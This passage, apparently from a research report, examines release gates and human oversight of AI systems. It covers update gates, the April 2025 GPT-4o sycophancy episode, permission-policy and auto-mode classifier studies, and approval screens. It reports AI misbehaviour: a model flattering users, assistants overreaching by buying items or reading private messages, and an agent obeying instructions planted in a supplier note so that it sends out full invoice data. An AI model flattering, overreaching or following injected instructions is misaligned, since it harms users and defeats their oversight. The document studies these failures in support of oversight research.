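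*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests checking where the data came from and which model produced it instead. A gate could then reject data from any model that had failed its safety tests, however harmless the text looked. Nobody has yet shown that dangerous traits often spread this way in practice, and most of these experiments use a model's favourite animal as the trait because it is easy to measure.

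### What people can check

A human reviewer would have no better chance with the number lists than a format check, because they contain nothing a person could recognise. A person can often judge ordinary text better than a word list can, but there is far too much of it to read. The main stage of training in *Deep Ignorance* used about 410 million documents. One person reading a document a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,400 years to get through them. Even the 8.4% that the word list flagged would take almost 290 years, so at this scale a gate's doubtful cases can't simply be passed to a person.

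People's judgment enters mostly through the examples that define what the filter should remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, experts had sorted the scientific papers used as examples, but these looked very different from most web pages, so the team had a language model label about 75,000 web documents and added them. When the team tested the word list on the papers alone, 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. With the web documents included, the figure was 44%, but this partly measures agreement with the language model's labels. Rathi and Radford also used language models for most of their labels, and chose some settings by personally looking at the results.

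People's other job is to read samples. This works well for finding false blocks, because a reviewer can draw from the removed documents. A sample of 50 documents, like the one for "gay" in C4, is enough to show that harmless removals are common, although the true share could be anywhere from about 24% to 50%.

Misses are much harder to find this way. If one in 10,000 of the documents that passed is dangerous, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them at random has less than a 10% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 30,000. A better approach is to check where errors are likely, such as among documents that scored just below the classifier's limit, and to test what the trained model has learned.

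Random samples can also miss harm to small groups. Only 0.07% of the pages left in C4 were in African American English, so a random sample of 1,000 pages would contain fewer than one on average. Dodge and colleagues found the problem by comparing removal rates across dialects, which required someone to suspect a difference first. Reviewers sometimes also need knowledge that the developers lack. Dodge and colleagues mention an audit in which 51 volunteers who spoke 70 languages examined five multilingual web collections, partly to check whether the text was in the language on its label.

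## Tests of gates on model updates, and a bad update that passed

Testing a trained model shows what its data filter let through. An update gate blocks the release of a new version unless it passes such tests. The new version may have different parameters or be the same model with new written instructions.

### From candidate to rollback

Suppose the shop wants to replace the model that answers its customers. The developers first choose a candidate, the exact version they want to release, and stop changing it, because the test results may not hold if they change it later.

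Developers run the updated model and the current version on the same held-out examples, which were not used to build the update, and the gate compares the results. Without this comparison, a limit such as "at least 85% correct" would allow an update that lowers accuracy from 92% to 86%. The gate may also set minimum scores for groups of customers.

If the candidate passes, the developers give it to a small share of customers, perhaps 1%, and watch for complaints and odd refunds. This limited release can reveal problems that don't appear in the test examples. If nothing goes wrong, everyone gets the new version. The developers keep the old version so they can return to it, which is called a rollback, but this doesn't recover refunds that the new version has already paid. For some medical devices, a regulator can approve this kind of plan in advance.

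The table shows one decision with invented numbers. The shop tests both versions on 1,000 customer messages.

| Language | Messages | Current version correct | Candidate correct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 810 (90.0%) | 846 (94.0%) | +4.0 points |
| Spanish | 100 | 85 (85.0%) | 73 (73.0%) | −12.0 points |
| All | 1,000 | 895 (89.5%) | 919 (91.9%) | +2.4 points |

A gate that compares only the overall averages allows this update. Spanish messages are a tenth of the test, so their 12-point loss lowers the average by only 1.2 points, while the gain in English raises it by 3.6. A gate that also limits each group's loss to 3 points blocks the update.

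The loss in Spanish is probably real if, for example, the candidate got 15 messages wrong that the current version had answered correctly, and fixed only 3. If the update made no real difference in Spanish, a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. With only 20 Spanish messages, one more wrong answer would lower the score by 5 points and block the update.

Minimum scores for many groups also cause false blocks. If each of 20 groups has an independent 5% chance of failing by bad luck, a harmless update fails in at least one of them 64% of the time.

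A manager who saw the table might think of using the candidate for English and keeping the current version for Spanish. The gate can't return that verdict unless somebody has written it in.

### An agent that repairs itself

Some AI agents now propose changes to themselves, and an update gate may be the only check before those changes take effect. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) tested such a gate on an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. The questions came from LongMemEval, a public 500-question benchmark.

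In each run, the system used 50 questions to find the agent's most common kind of failure. A language model then wrote a repair, by adding to the agent's instructions or by changing how the agent selects old messages. Each repair had to pass four checks. A program inspected the repair's code, then ran it in isolation. On the 50 questions, the repair had to reduce the failures it targeted without lowering overall accuracy. Finally, on 100 held-out questions, the agent had to do at least as well with the repair as without it.

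Nakajima did this five times with different selections of questions. The table gives the results on the held-out questions.

| Run | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers fixed | Answers broken | Repairs adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 82% | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 77% | 83% | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 71% | 76% | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 78% | 88% | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 78% | 79% | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The gate adopted 14 of 44 proposed repairs. The test on the first 50 questions rejected 27, and the code inspection rejected 1. The held-out test then rejected only 2, though Nakajima credits it with rejecting many repairs that fitted the first 50 questions too closely. The held-out questions were more useful for measuring the size of the gains. In an earlier run, accuracy rose by 18 points on the questions used to build the repairs, but by only 4 on the held-out ones.

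The gate checked only overall accuracy, so a repair that made some answers worse could still pass. In run A, the repair instructed the agent to use the latest figure when two conversations disagreed. This helped with some questions, but the agent then failed one about how many times the user had worn a pair of shoes, which required adding up several mentions. No type of question got worse overall in that run, though some types had too few questions to tell.

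Run E shows that accuracy can fall when a gate requires only that a change do no harm. Nakajima estimates that accuracy varies by about 2 to 4 points between identical runs, because the model doesn't always give the same answers. A useless repair that changes ten answers at random would pass the held-out test about 62% of the time. One repair in run E raised the agent's accuracy to 85%, but the gate then accepted others that each passed a comparison with the version before, until accuracy was back at 79%.

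Nakajima suggests requiring a gain of about 2 points and stopping once the gains level off. The five changes to the agent's instructions in run E had measured gains of 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points. The higher minimum would have blocked the last two changes, but also the first. He hasn't tested either suggestion.

### How a test set wears out

These runs used the same 100 questions to choose which repairs to keep and then to measure how much the agent had improved. The model that wrote the repairs had no access to the questions, but some repairs score well by luck, so choosing them by score makes the measured improvement too high.

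Suppose that all the candidates are equally good and would each answer a share p of all possible questions correctly. If k of them take a test with n questions and the developer keeps the best, its expected score is about

p + c_k √(p(1 − p)/n),

where c_k is 1.16 for 5 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With p = 80%, this gives:

| Candidates tried | Best score on 100 questions | Best score on 1,000 questions |
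|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 84.7% | 81.5% |
| 20 | 87.5% | 82.4% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 83.2% |

The candidate that scored 90% would still answer only 80% of new questions correctly. The formula assumes that the candidates' luck is independent, but successive versions of one agent give mostly the same answers, so the real effect is usually smaller. The problem is the same whether a program or a developer tries 20 versions and keeps the best one.

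Nakajima's gate sent only 16 repairs to the held-out test across all five runs, which limited how much repeated use could weaken the test. But each new repair built on those already adopted, so later repairs depended on earlier results from the same questions. He proposes a final test on a third set of questions that the system never uses to make decisions. No one has done this yet, and the gains in the table are probably somewhat too high. They are also uncertain, since only run D's gain remains statistically significant after a correction for testing five runs.

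A developer can keep a test reliable for longer by using a larger test set, limiting the number of attempts or replacing some of the questions. If the questions change, old and new scores are no longer comparable, so the developer also has to run the new test on the current version.

### A gate on changes to a shared rule

In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, O'Hare (2026) built a gate that also accounts for the number of candidates. He imagines several firms that apply the same published rule, such as a voltage limit for electronic parts in spacecraft. Each firm has private test records that may show the rule is wrong for its own parts. A firm can propose an exception, which software turns into an edit to the parameters of a small neural network that all the firms share.

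The main experiments used invented data for three firms. Each firm could choose among 126 exceptions, all of which made the rule stricter, or propose none. A program found the exception that best fitted the firm's records, and the gate then decided whether the evidence was good enough. If a is the number of records that the exception gets right and the published rule gets wrong, and b is the number for which the opposite holds, the exception passes when

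a − b ≥ m and p̂ ≤ α.

The value p̂ estimates how often luck alone would produce an improvement this large. The program creates 199 artificial sets of records in which the published rule is correct apart from random errors. For each set, it searches all the exceptions again and finds the largest improvement, so p̂ allows for the luck that comes from picking the best exception. If 9 of these 199 improvements are at least as large as the real one, p̂ is (1 + 9)/(1 + 199) = 0.05.

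O'Hare tried a strict gate (m = 3, α = 0.05) and a loose one (m = 1, α = 0.2). With 30 error-free records per firm, the strict gate lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points compared with no gate, and the loose gate lowered it by 0.1. The table shows the loose gate's results in two harder tests. A proposal counts as harmful if it makes decisions about the firm's own parts less accurate than they would be under the published rule.

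| | Accuracy, no gate | Accuracy, with gate | Harmful share of proposals, no gate | Harmful share of proposals, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the records are wrong | 94.8% | 94.5% | 28.0% | 17.8% |
| No available exception is exactly right | 95.3% | 95.3% | 26.1% | 19.9% |

The gate made harmful proposals less common but didn't raise accuracy in any of the experiments, because it also blocked exceptions that would have helped. That loss cancelled out the benefit or slightly outweighed it. In a further experiment, a network trained on shared data replaced the published rule as the base for the exceptions, and the gate lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 94.3%. Such a gate is worth using if accepting a harmful change is worse than missing an improvement, a difference that average accuracy doesn't measure.

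The loose gate also let more bad exceptions through. When the published rule was right and a tenth of the records were wrong, it passed a bad exception in 4.3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the strict gate. With 100 records per firm, the loose gate's rate rose to 6.2%, above the 5% limit O'Hare had set when he chose its settings.

The gate can't detect whether the records are about the right parts. When O'Hare gave each firm another firm's records, the loose gate let an exception through in 78% of cases, and 83% of those exceptions were harmful. A data gate without reliable provenance has the same weakness. O'Hare would add a second test on examples that none of the firms had chosen, but he knows of no field where such a set of examples exists.

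If one did, the firms could gradually make it ineffective by submitting repeated proposals. In a pilot where firms could veto each other's proposals based on their private records, one firm could work out from nine votes that another's secret limit was about 37. The actual limit was 38. O'Hare therefore suggests giving each firm a fixed number of attempts and not telling it which examples a rejected proposal failed.

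Some of the gate's other checks cover every possible case. The network has a finite number of valid inputs, so software can try them all and confirm that an exception changes no decision about another firm's parts. Each exception also has its own part of the network, so removing one undoes its effects exactly and leaves later exceptions intact. Developers usually can't undo a single change to an ordinary trained model this way.

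O'Hare tested his own design, and all the evidence on accuracy comes from artificial data. In the main experiments, the correct exception was always one the program could choose.

### Approved rules that didn't help

Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2026), in *Admitted Is Not Effective*, tested whether changes that pass a gate improve a system. Their system used AI agents to plan, write, review and correct changes to software. The agents that planned, wrote and corrected the code began with 36 written working rules. After every ten tasks, another agent read the review comments and proposed new rules or edits to old ones.

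A gate called the Notary decided which proposals to admit. First, a program limited the number of edits and checked that the review comments cited as evidence existed. A language model then judged whether the comments showed the same problem in at least two tasks and whether the proposal contradicted an existing rule.

The team ran the system four times, twice on each of two open-source projects, with 100 tasks per run. The Notary admitted 55 of 89 proposals. It rejected 25 for lack of evidence, 8 because they cited comments that didn't exist, and 1 because it contradicted another rule. The team then gave the agents 60 new tasks from each project, using the original rules and the final rules from each run.

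| Over 240 attempts | Original rules | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, according to hidden tests | 62 | 56 |
| Review comments | 114 | 100 |
| Median time per task | 21.5 minutes | 22.5 minutes |

None of these differences shows an improvement. The drop in solved tasks could be due to chance. The drop in review comments may not mean the code improved, because two sets of attempts with the same original rules had produced 24 and 39 comments on one project. The agents got stuck while planning 52 times instead of 71, but this could also be due to chance, because the team made ten comparisons of this kind.

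The Notary checked whether a proposal had evidence behind it but did not test whether it worked. There was also little evidence, because the reviewing agent produced only 0.45 review comments per task on average, when Gullstrand Heander and colleagues had expected about six. No rule was deleted, partly because nobody recorded whether a rule had reduced the problem that led to it.

The agents may also have ignored some of the rules. To test this, the team planted two rules that were easy to check. The agents followed a rule to add a comment to each changed file in 65% of files, but followed a similar rule for each changed function in only 16% of functions. Most of the admitted rules couldn't be checked this way, because about two thirds told the agents to "verify" something, which leaves no trace in the finished code.

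The experiment could have missed a small improvement because the outcome varied across the four attempts on only 17 of the 120 new tasks. The same language model both proposed and judged the rules.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues recommend that each proposal for a new rule state its intended effect. The gate would admit the rule only if repeated tasks showed that effect, and remove it if the effect faded. This would take a lot of testing. They estimate that detecting a drop of 0.2 review comments per task would take about 225 pairs of repeated tasks, while their system considered new rules after every ten.

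Like Nakajima and O'Hare, they tested a system they had built. But they published their plan before the experiment and measured success with tests from the projects' real fixes, which the agents never saw.

Records of a gate's approval rate are much weaker evidence. Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, describe a gate that an agent must pass before it can report a task as finished. In their system, 1,791 of 1,800 checks with a known outcome ended in success. They warn that this figure isn't a success rate for tasks. Nearly all the records came from one source, only 17 came from real use, and the system had never had to perform a real rollback.

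### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. It flattered them, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice from the following week, says that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback from users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, describes how the update got through the review.

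The update combined several changes, including better use of users' feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but those tests couldn't show the combined effect. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

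Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of the model's personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. The company also had safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. It tracked hallucination and deception, but those results didn't normally block a release. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its published principles for model behaviour discourage sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk.

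OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared it with the current version on thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the update. But OpenAI had used the same kind of rating to train the model, so the trial wasn't an independent check. A model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial whether or not its answers were good for them.

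The company also had experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some reported that this one felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results from the tests and the trial, and released the update because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

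The company watched the new version for two days, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its review process. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the user trial looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It also said it would announce small updates and describe their known limitations.

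The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the tests and the trial over the testers. That criticism is fair, but people made this decision, and no fixed rule required OpenAI to release the update once the numbers looked good. The automated tests missed the problem because nobody had written one for it. The testers noticed something wrong but couldn't say exactly what, and the decision-makers gave their warning too little weight.

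The case shows that a person can notice a fault that tests don't cover, but not how reliable such impressions are. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, but it doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about one that turned out fine. If that happens often, blocking updates because of testers' impressions would stop many good ones. The case also became public because the update went wrong, and everything known about the review comes from the company that ran it. OpenAI published no scores from the tests or the trial, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence for release was.

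### A candidate that a gate stopped

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a gate that did stop a misleading update, though in a much smaller system and without a public release. Soni built software that lets a small language model improve itself, and he requires developers to write a new feature's acceptance tests before building it. The adopted changes raised the model's accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70%. The gate automatically rejected one candidate update that only made the model more confident and another that made it worse.

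The overconfident candidate and the GPT-4o update could both look like improvements to someone who relied on the wrong signal, confidence in the first case and users' approval in the second. Soni's gate could stop its candidate because it had a test for overconfidence, while OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The evidence is only a demonstration by the system's own developer, and it doesn't show how the gate would handle a fault that nobody had expected.

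Soni also tests the checks themselves. For each safety property his software verifies, he writes deliberately broken versions of the system and confirms that the check rejects them. One broken version lets an action skip the required authorisation. A company could test its release process similarly by training a deliberately flattering model and seeing whether the process blocks it.

In Soni's system, the software may make its own policy stricter without asking anyone, but a person has to approve any change that makes it looser. This protects against changes that would allow more dangerous actions. But a policy that keeps getting stricter will cause more false blocks, and removing them depends on a person reading the proposals carefully enough to know which restrictions the system can safely drop.

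## Experiments comparing human review with rules and automated checks

Soni's software relies on a person to read each proposed loosening of the policy carefully, and every gate that returns "ask" relies on people in the same way. Experimenters can measure how well people do this by mixing actions that a reviewer should stop into a series of requests and counting how many of those actions people approve. They can then test a rule or an automated check on the same actions and compare the results.

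### Three ways to supervise an assistant

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three designs for controlling an AI assistant. The 113 participants, none of whom had a professional background in software, all supervised the same simulated day, in which the assistant sorted their email, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans.

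Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks the user set. The other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request. For example, the user needed a ride to the airport, but the assistant also tried to buy a $25 lounge pass.

In one design, participants approved or denied every action. In another, a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each action with the user's task, and the software then either ran the action or asked the participant. In the rules design, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" before the day began for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. All other actions, such as adding a trip to the calendar, ran automatically.

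| | Approve each action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions that ran | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.1 to 32.1 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three designs. The rules reduced the number of requests, but it isn't clear that they saved time over such a short day.

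### Rules that mostly said "ask"

The 35 participants in this group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask" rules, 16 were "never" rules and 10 were "allow" rules. They faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to approval requests, and participants approved 133 of them when asked, so 148 overreach actions ran.

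This explains why the rules added little protection, but not why people with rules were less protected than people without any. Someone who sets every rule to "ask" gets roughly the same requests as someone who reviews each action without rules, and could give the same answers. But the people who wrote rules said yes much more often to all seven actions. The table shows how often participants approved each action when the software asked them.

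| Overreach action | Approve each action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add travel insurance for 12 dollars | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
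| Buy a 25-dollar lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

If the people who wrote rules had approved 40.3% of their requests, as the people without rules did, about 39% of the overreaching actions would have run. The rules would then have worked about as well as having people approve or reject each action.

Part of the gap may arise because some of the most cautious participants are missing from the last column. Those who chose "never" for private information got no request to read private messages. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if everyone who got no request would have refused it, the rule writers would still have approved 133 of 245 actions, or 54%.

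Tiredness is an unlikely explanation too, since the rule writers answered fewer requests than the people without rules. Perhaps people who have just written rules assume the software has already filtered out the worst actions. Yan didn't collect participants' reasons, so this is only a guess.

The choice of "ask" is easier to understand, because three of the four categories contained both necessary actions and overreach, and the participants didn't know what the day would bring. If someone had chosen "never" for all four, the rules would have blocked all 7 overreach actions, but also 6 of the 11 necessary ones, including the ride to the airport. The interface offered no way to write a narrower rule, such as "spend up to 40 dollars on things I have asked for".

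This explains the rules on private information less well. Both actions in that category were overreach, so a "never" rule would not have blocked any acceptable action, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. People also changed their minds during the day. Participants received 56 requests from the software to approve a kind of overreach to which they had answered "never" in a questionnaire before the task, and they approved 24.

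The automated reviewer asked a person about all 7 overreach actions and only 3 of the 11 necessary ones, so a person had allowed every overreach action that ran in that design. If the software had blocked those ten actions instead of asking, no overreach would have run, but the user would have had no ride to the airport.

An action can also overreach without doing harm. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, and a traveller who accepts a 12-dollar insurance offer may want the insurance. Yan measures whether an action went beyond the task and treats the user's preferences separately. The 20-point gap shows that the rules were less effective at keeping the assistant within its task, which matters more for the private messages than for the phone call.

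No participant had real money or messages at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. Assignment was also not fully random, because Yan recruited 19 of the 35 rule writers later and assigned them all to the rules design. Among the participants who were randomly assigned, the gap between rules and approval of each action was 25.0 points, but only 16 of them wrote rules.

In real use, the software would also have to work out which category each tool belongs to. Yan built a program that does this by having a language model read the tool's name and description. In a test on 120 tools, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of the tools it shouldn't have. A rule that looks fixed to the user may therefore depend on how a language model interprets the developer's description of the tool.

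Participants felt similarly in control in all three designs, although the rules protected them less. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparable result from a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a programming agent. They felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the faults. Asking users whether they feel in control therefore reveals little about how many errors they catch.

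### One dangerous command among many

In Yan's experiment, more than a third of the actions were overreach, but a programmer supervising an agent may approve dozens of harmless commands before a harmful one appears. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment closer to this situation.

Auto mode is a learned gate for Anthropic's programming agent. A classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's environment. The administrator's fixed rules still apply before the classifier runs, except for "allow" rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.

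Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous would have run, whichever answer the tester gave. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

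The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, and the rest of this table is calculated from those figures.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The two checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone. The testers refused only 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, an even lower share than of the commands it caught.

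The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

This fits the idea of approval fatigue, as does other work. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe growing less careful over time, clicking through prompts they recognised and sometimes skipping the review when in a hurry. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as limited. A gate that escalates 500 actions a day may be less safe than one that escalates five, because the routine cases use up the attention needed for the dangerous one. But the paper's results come from a model of reviewers, not from tests on people.

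Anthropic's figures don't prove that the earlier prompts caused the decline. The article doesn't say whether the number of prompts before the dangerous one was set at random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

Fatigue also can't be the main reason for the misses. Even early in a session, the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Sending people fewer prompts might bring the share they catch back up to 17%, but they would still approve most of the dangerous commands. In Yan's experiment, too, the people who got fewer requests were no more careful with them.

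### What the 89% leaves out

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment when it announced auto mode as the default for most subscribers, so an independent repetition would be useful. It would also be fairly simple to run.

The testers were also working in an environment set up for the study, so they had less reason to read a command that deletes files than a developer who might lose a month of her own work. It's hard to say how much this matters, though users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary work.

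Anthropic doesn't compare false blocks, which is the biggest gap in the experiment. A gate that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Judging auto mode against the testers also requires knowing how often each of them stopped harmless commands. In a session with 200 harmless commands, a false-block rate of 1% means two needless interruptions. A rate of 10% means twenty, and many users would probably switch the gate off.

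A false block does less harm here than in some other systems, because the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The cases that the classifier handles worst therefore go to human review, which did so badly in the experiment.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which may be consistent with the experiment's results. The experiment measured only testers clicking through prompts, and an engineer checking one major change works under different conditions.

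### Why the two experiments don't conflict

Yan found that people do better than rules, while Anthropic found that people do much worse than an automated check. These results are hard to compare because the experiments differ in almost everything that could affect them.

| | Yan | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 113 without software backgrounds | 1,053 paid testers in a coding study |
| Task | Email, travel and purchases | Programming |
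| What they should have stopped | 7 of 18 actions, some fairly harmless | One clearly dangerous command |
| Gates tested | Users' own broad rules, and a model that asks when in doubt | A classifier that blocks |
| Stopped by people who approved each action | About 60% | 13.6% |

Two differences between the tasks could each account for much of the gap in the last row, so the row doesn't show that ordinary users are better reviewers than professional testers. Yan's participants read short descriptions in plain language, while the testers had to recognise a dangerous command in the middle of other work. Yan's participants also met overreach so often that they had reason to look for it, whereas most of the testers' prompts were harmless.

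The automated checks had more similar detection rates. Yan's reviewer flagged all 7 overreach actions, and Anthropic's classifier flagged 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's gate blocked what it flagged, while Yan's software asked the user, who approved nearly half. So changing a gate's verdict from "block" to "ask" may remove much of its protection, even if the gate detects the same cases.

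Neither experiment tested fixed rules written by experts, such as the cancellation gate in the airline benchmark. Yan's result concerns rules that people wrote in a few moments for four very broad categories, so it gives no reason to think a reviewer would beat a well-tested rule on the cases the rule covers.

### What the approval screen shows

Reviewers may also do badly because the screen doesn't show them what is wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

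Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four screens for such requests. The simplest shows a short description of the action. The second adds the exact details of the tool call. The third also shows the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's actions. The last contains the same facts as the log, but connects them in one statement that the attachment contains material from the raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer still has to judge whether this breaks the instructions.

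Twenty volunteers used each screen, and each person decided on six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

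Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. People who saw the statement of consequences approved about 8 points fewer harmful actions than those who saw the log, but with so few participants this could be chance (the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). The statement didn't help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, and people approved 7 out of 30 of those with each screen.

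The fuller screens also take more time and may lead people to refuse more legitimate requests, which matters a great deal when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests are harmful and people behave as they did in the experiment. With the short description, they would stop 4 or 5 of the harmful requests and refuse about 80 legitimate ones, taking about four and a half hours. With the statement of consequences, they would stop 7 or 8 and refuse about 140, taking about nine hours.

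However, people would probably behave differently if harmful requests were rarer. Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, so reviewers had good reason to be suspicious. Reviewers who see one harmful request in a hundred may stop reading the statement, just as Anthropic's testers seem to have stopped reading commands. Hossain and colleagues name habituation as the main risk when violations are rare, and suggest that later studies vary how common violations are.

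The software behind the last screen can also work as a gate. Like FORGE, it tracks where data came from. It does this by recording which files the agent used to make each new file. It compares the origin of an outgoing file with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", where "unknown" means its records are incomplete. The gate blocks both violations and unknowns.

Hossain and colleagues ran two small language models as agents with and without this gate. In 240 runs with planted instructions, the agents carried out a forbidden action 110 times without the gate and 13 times with it. In 240 legitimate runs, they completed 214 tasks without the gate and 206 with it. But when part of the record was missing, the gate blocked so many unknowns that the completion rate dropped to 76.7%.

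These figures aren't directly comparable with the reviewers' results because the runs used different cases. But they suggest that human review adds little when the software can already trace a file's origin and the instructions are clear. Hossain and colleagues would send the unknowns to a reviewer and specify what evidence is missing, so that the reviewer has a question the gate can't answer.

A reviewer who relies on the statement also relies on the software that wrote it. In a separate test with 120 violations, the software missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6 more. When it misses a violation, the screen describes a harmless action, and the reviewer has less reason to check than with no statement. Nobody in the experiment saw a wrong statement, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice one.

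### A nearly absolute block in two hospitals

If people approve too much, an organisation can make refusal the default. The best experiment on the effects of doing this predates AI agents. It ran in two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007, and the epidemiologist Brian Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published it in 2010.

The drug warfarin prevents blood clots, but taking it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole considerably raises the risk of bleeding. Hospital software usually warns a doctor who orders both, but it gives so many warnings that doctors learn to ignore them. Strom's team therefore built what they called a nearly hard stop. According to Penn Medicine, the university's medical organisation, the software blocked the order unless the doctor certified that the patient needed both drugs, and the team deliberately made certifying inconvenient.

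Researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 doctors and other prescribers either to the block or to the existing procedure, in which a pharmacist warned them about the combination. They counted an alert as successful if the prescriber did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes.

| | Alerts | Successful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly hard stop | 194 | 111 | 57.2% |
| Existing procedure | 148 | 20 | 13.5% |

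The block was about four times as effective by this measure. But the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the group with the block had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the patients came to harm.

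The same board had at first refused to allow the trial because it thought the block so obviously effective that it would be unethical to leave the patients in the control group without it.

At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have succeeded anyway, so the block changed roughly 85 orders, with one known delay for about every 21 changed. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many serious bleeds the block prevented, which the trial was not designed to measure. The trial also counted every abandoned order as a success, even if the patient needed the drug, so the 57.2% success rate does not show the harm from blocking needed drugs.

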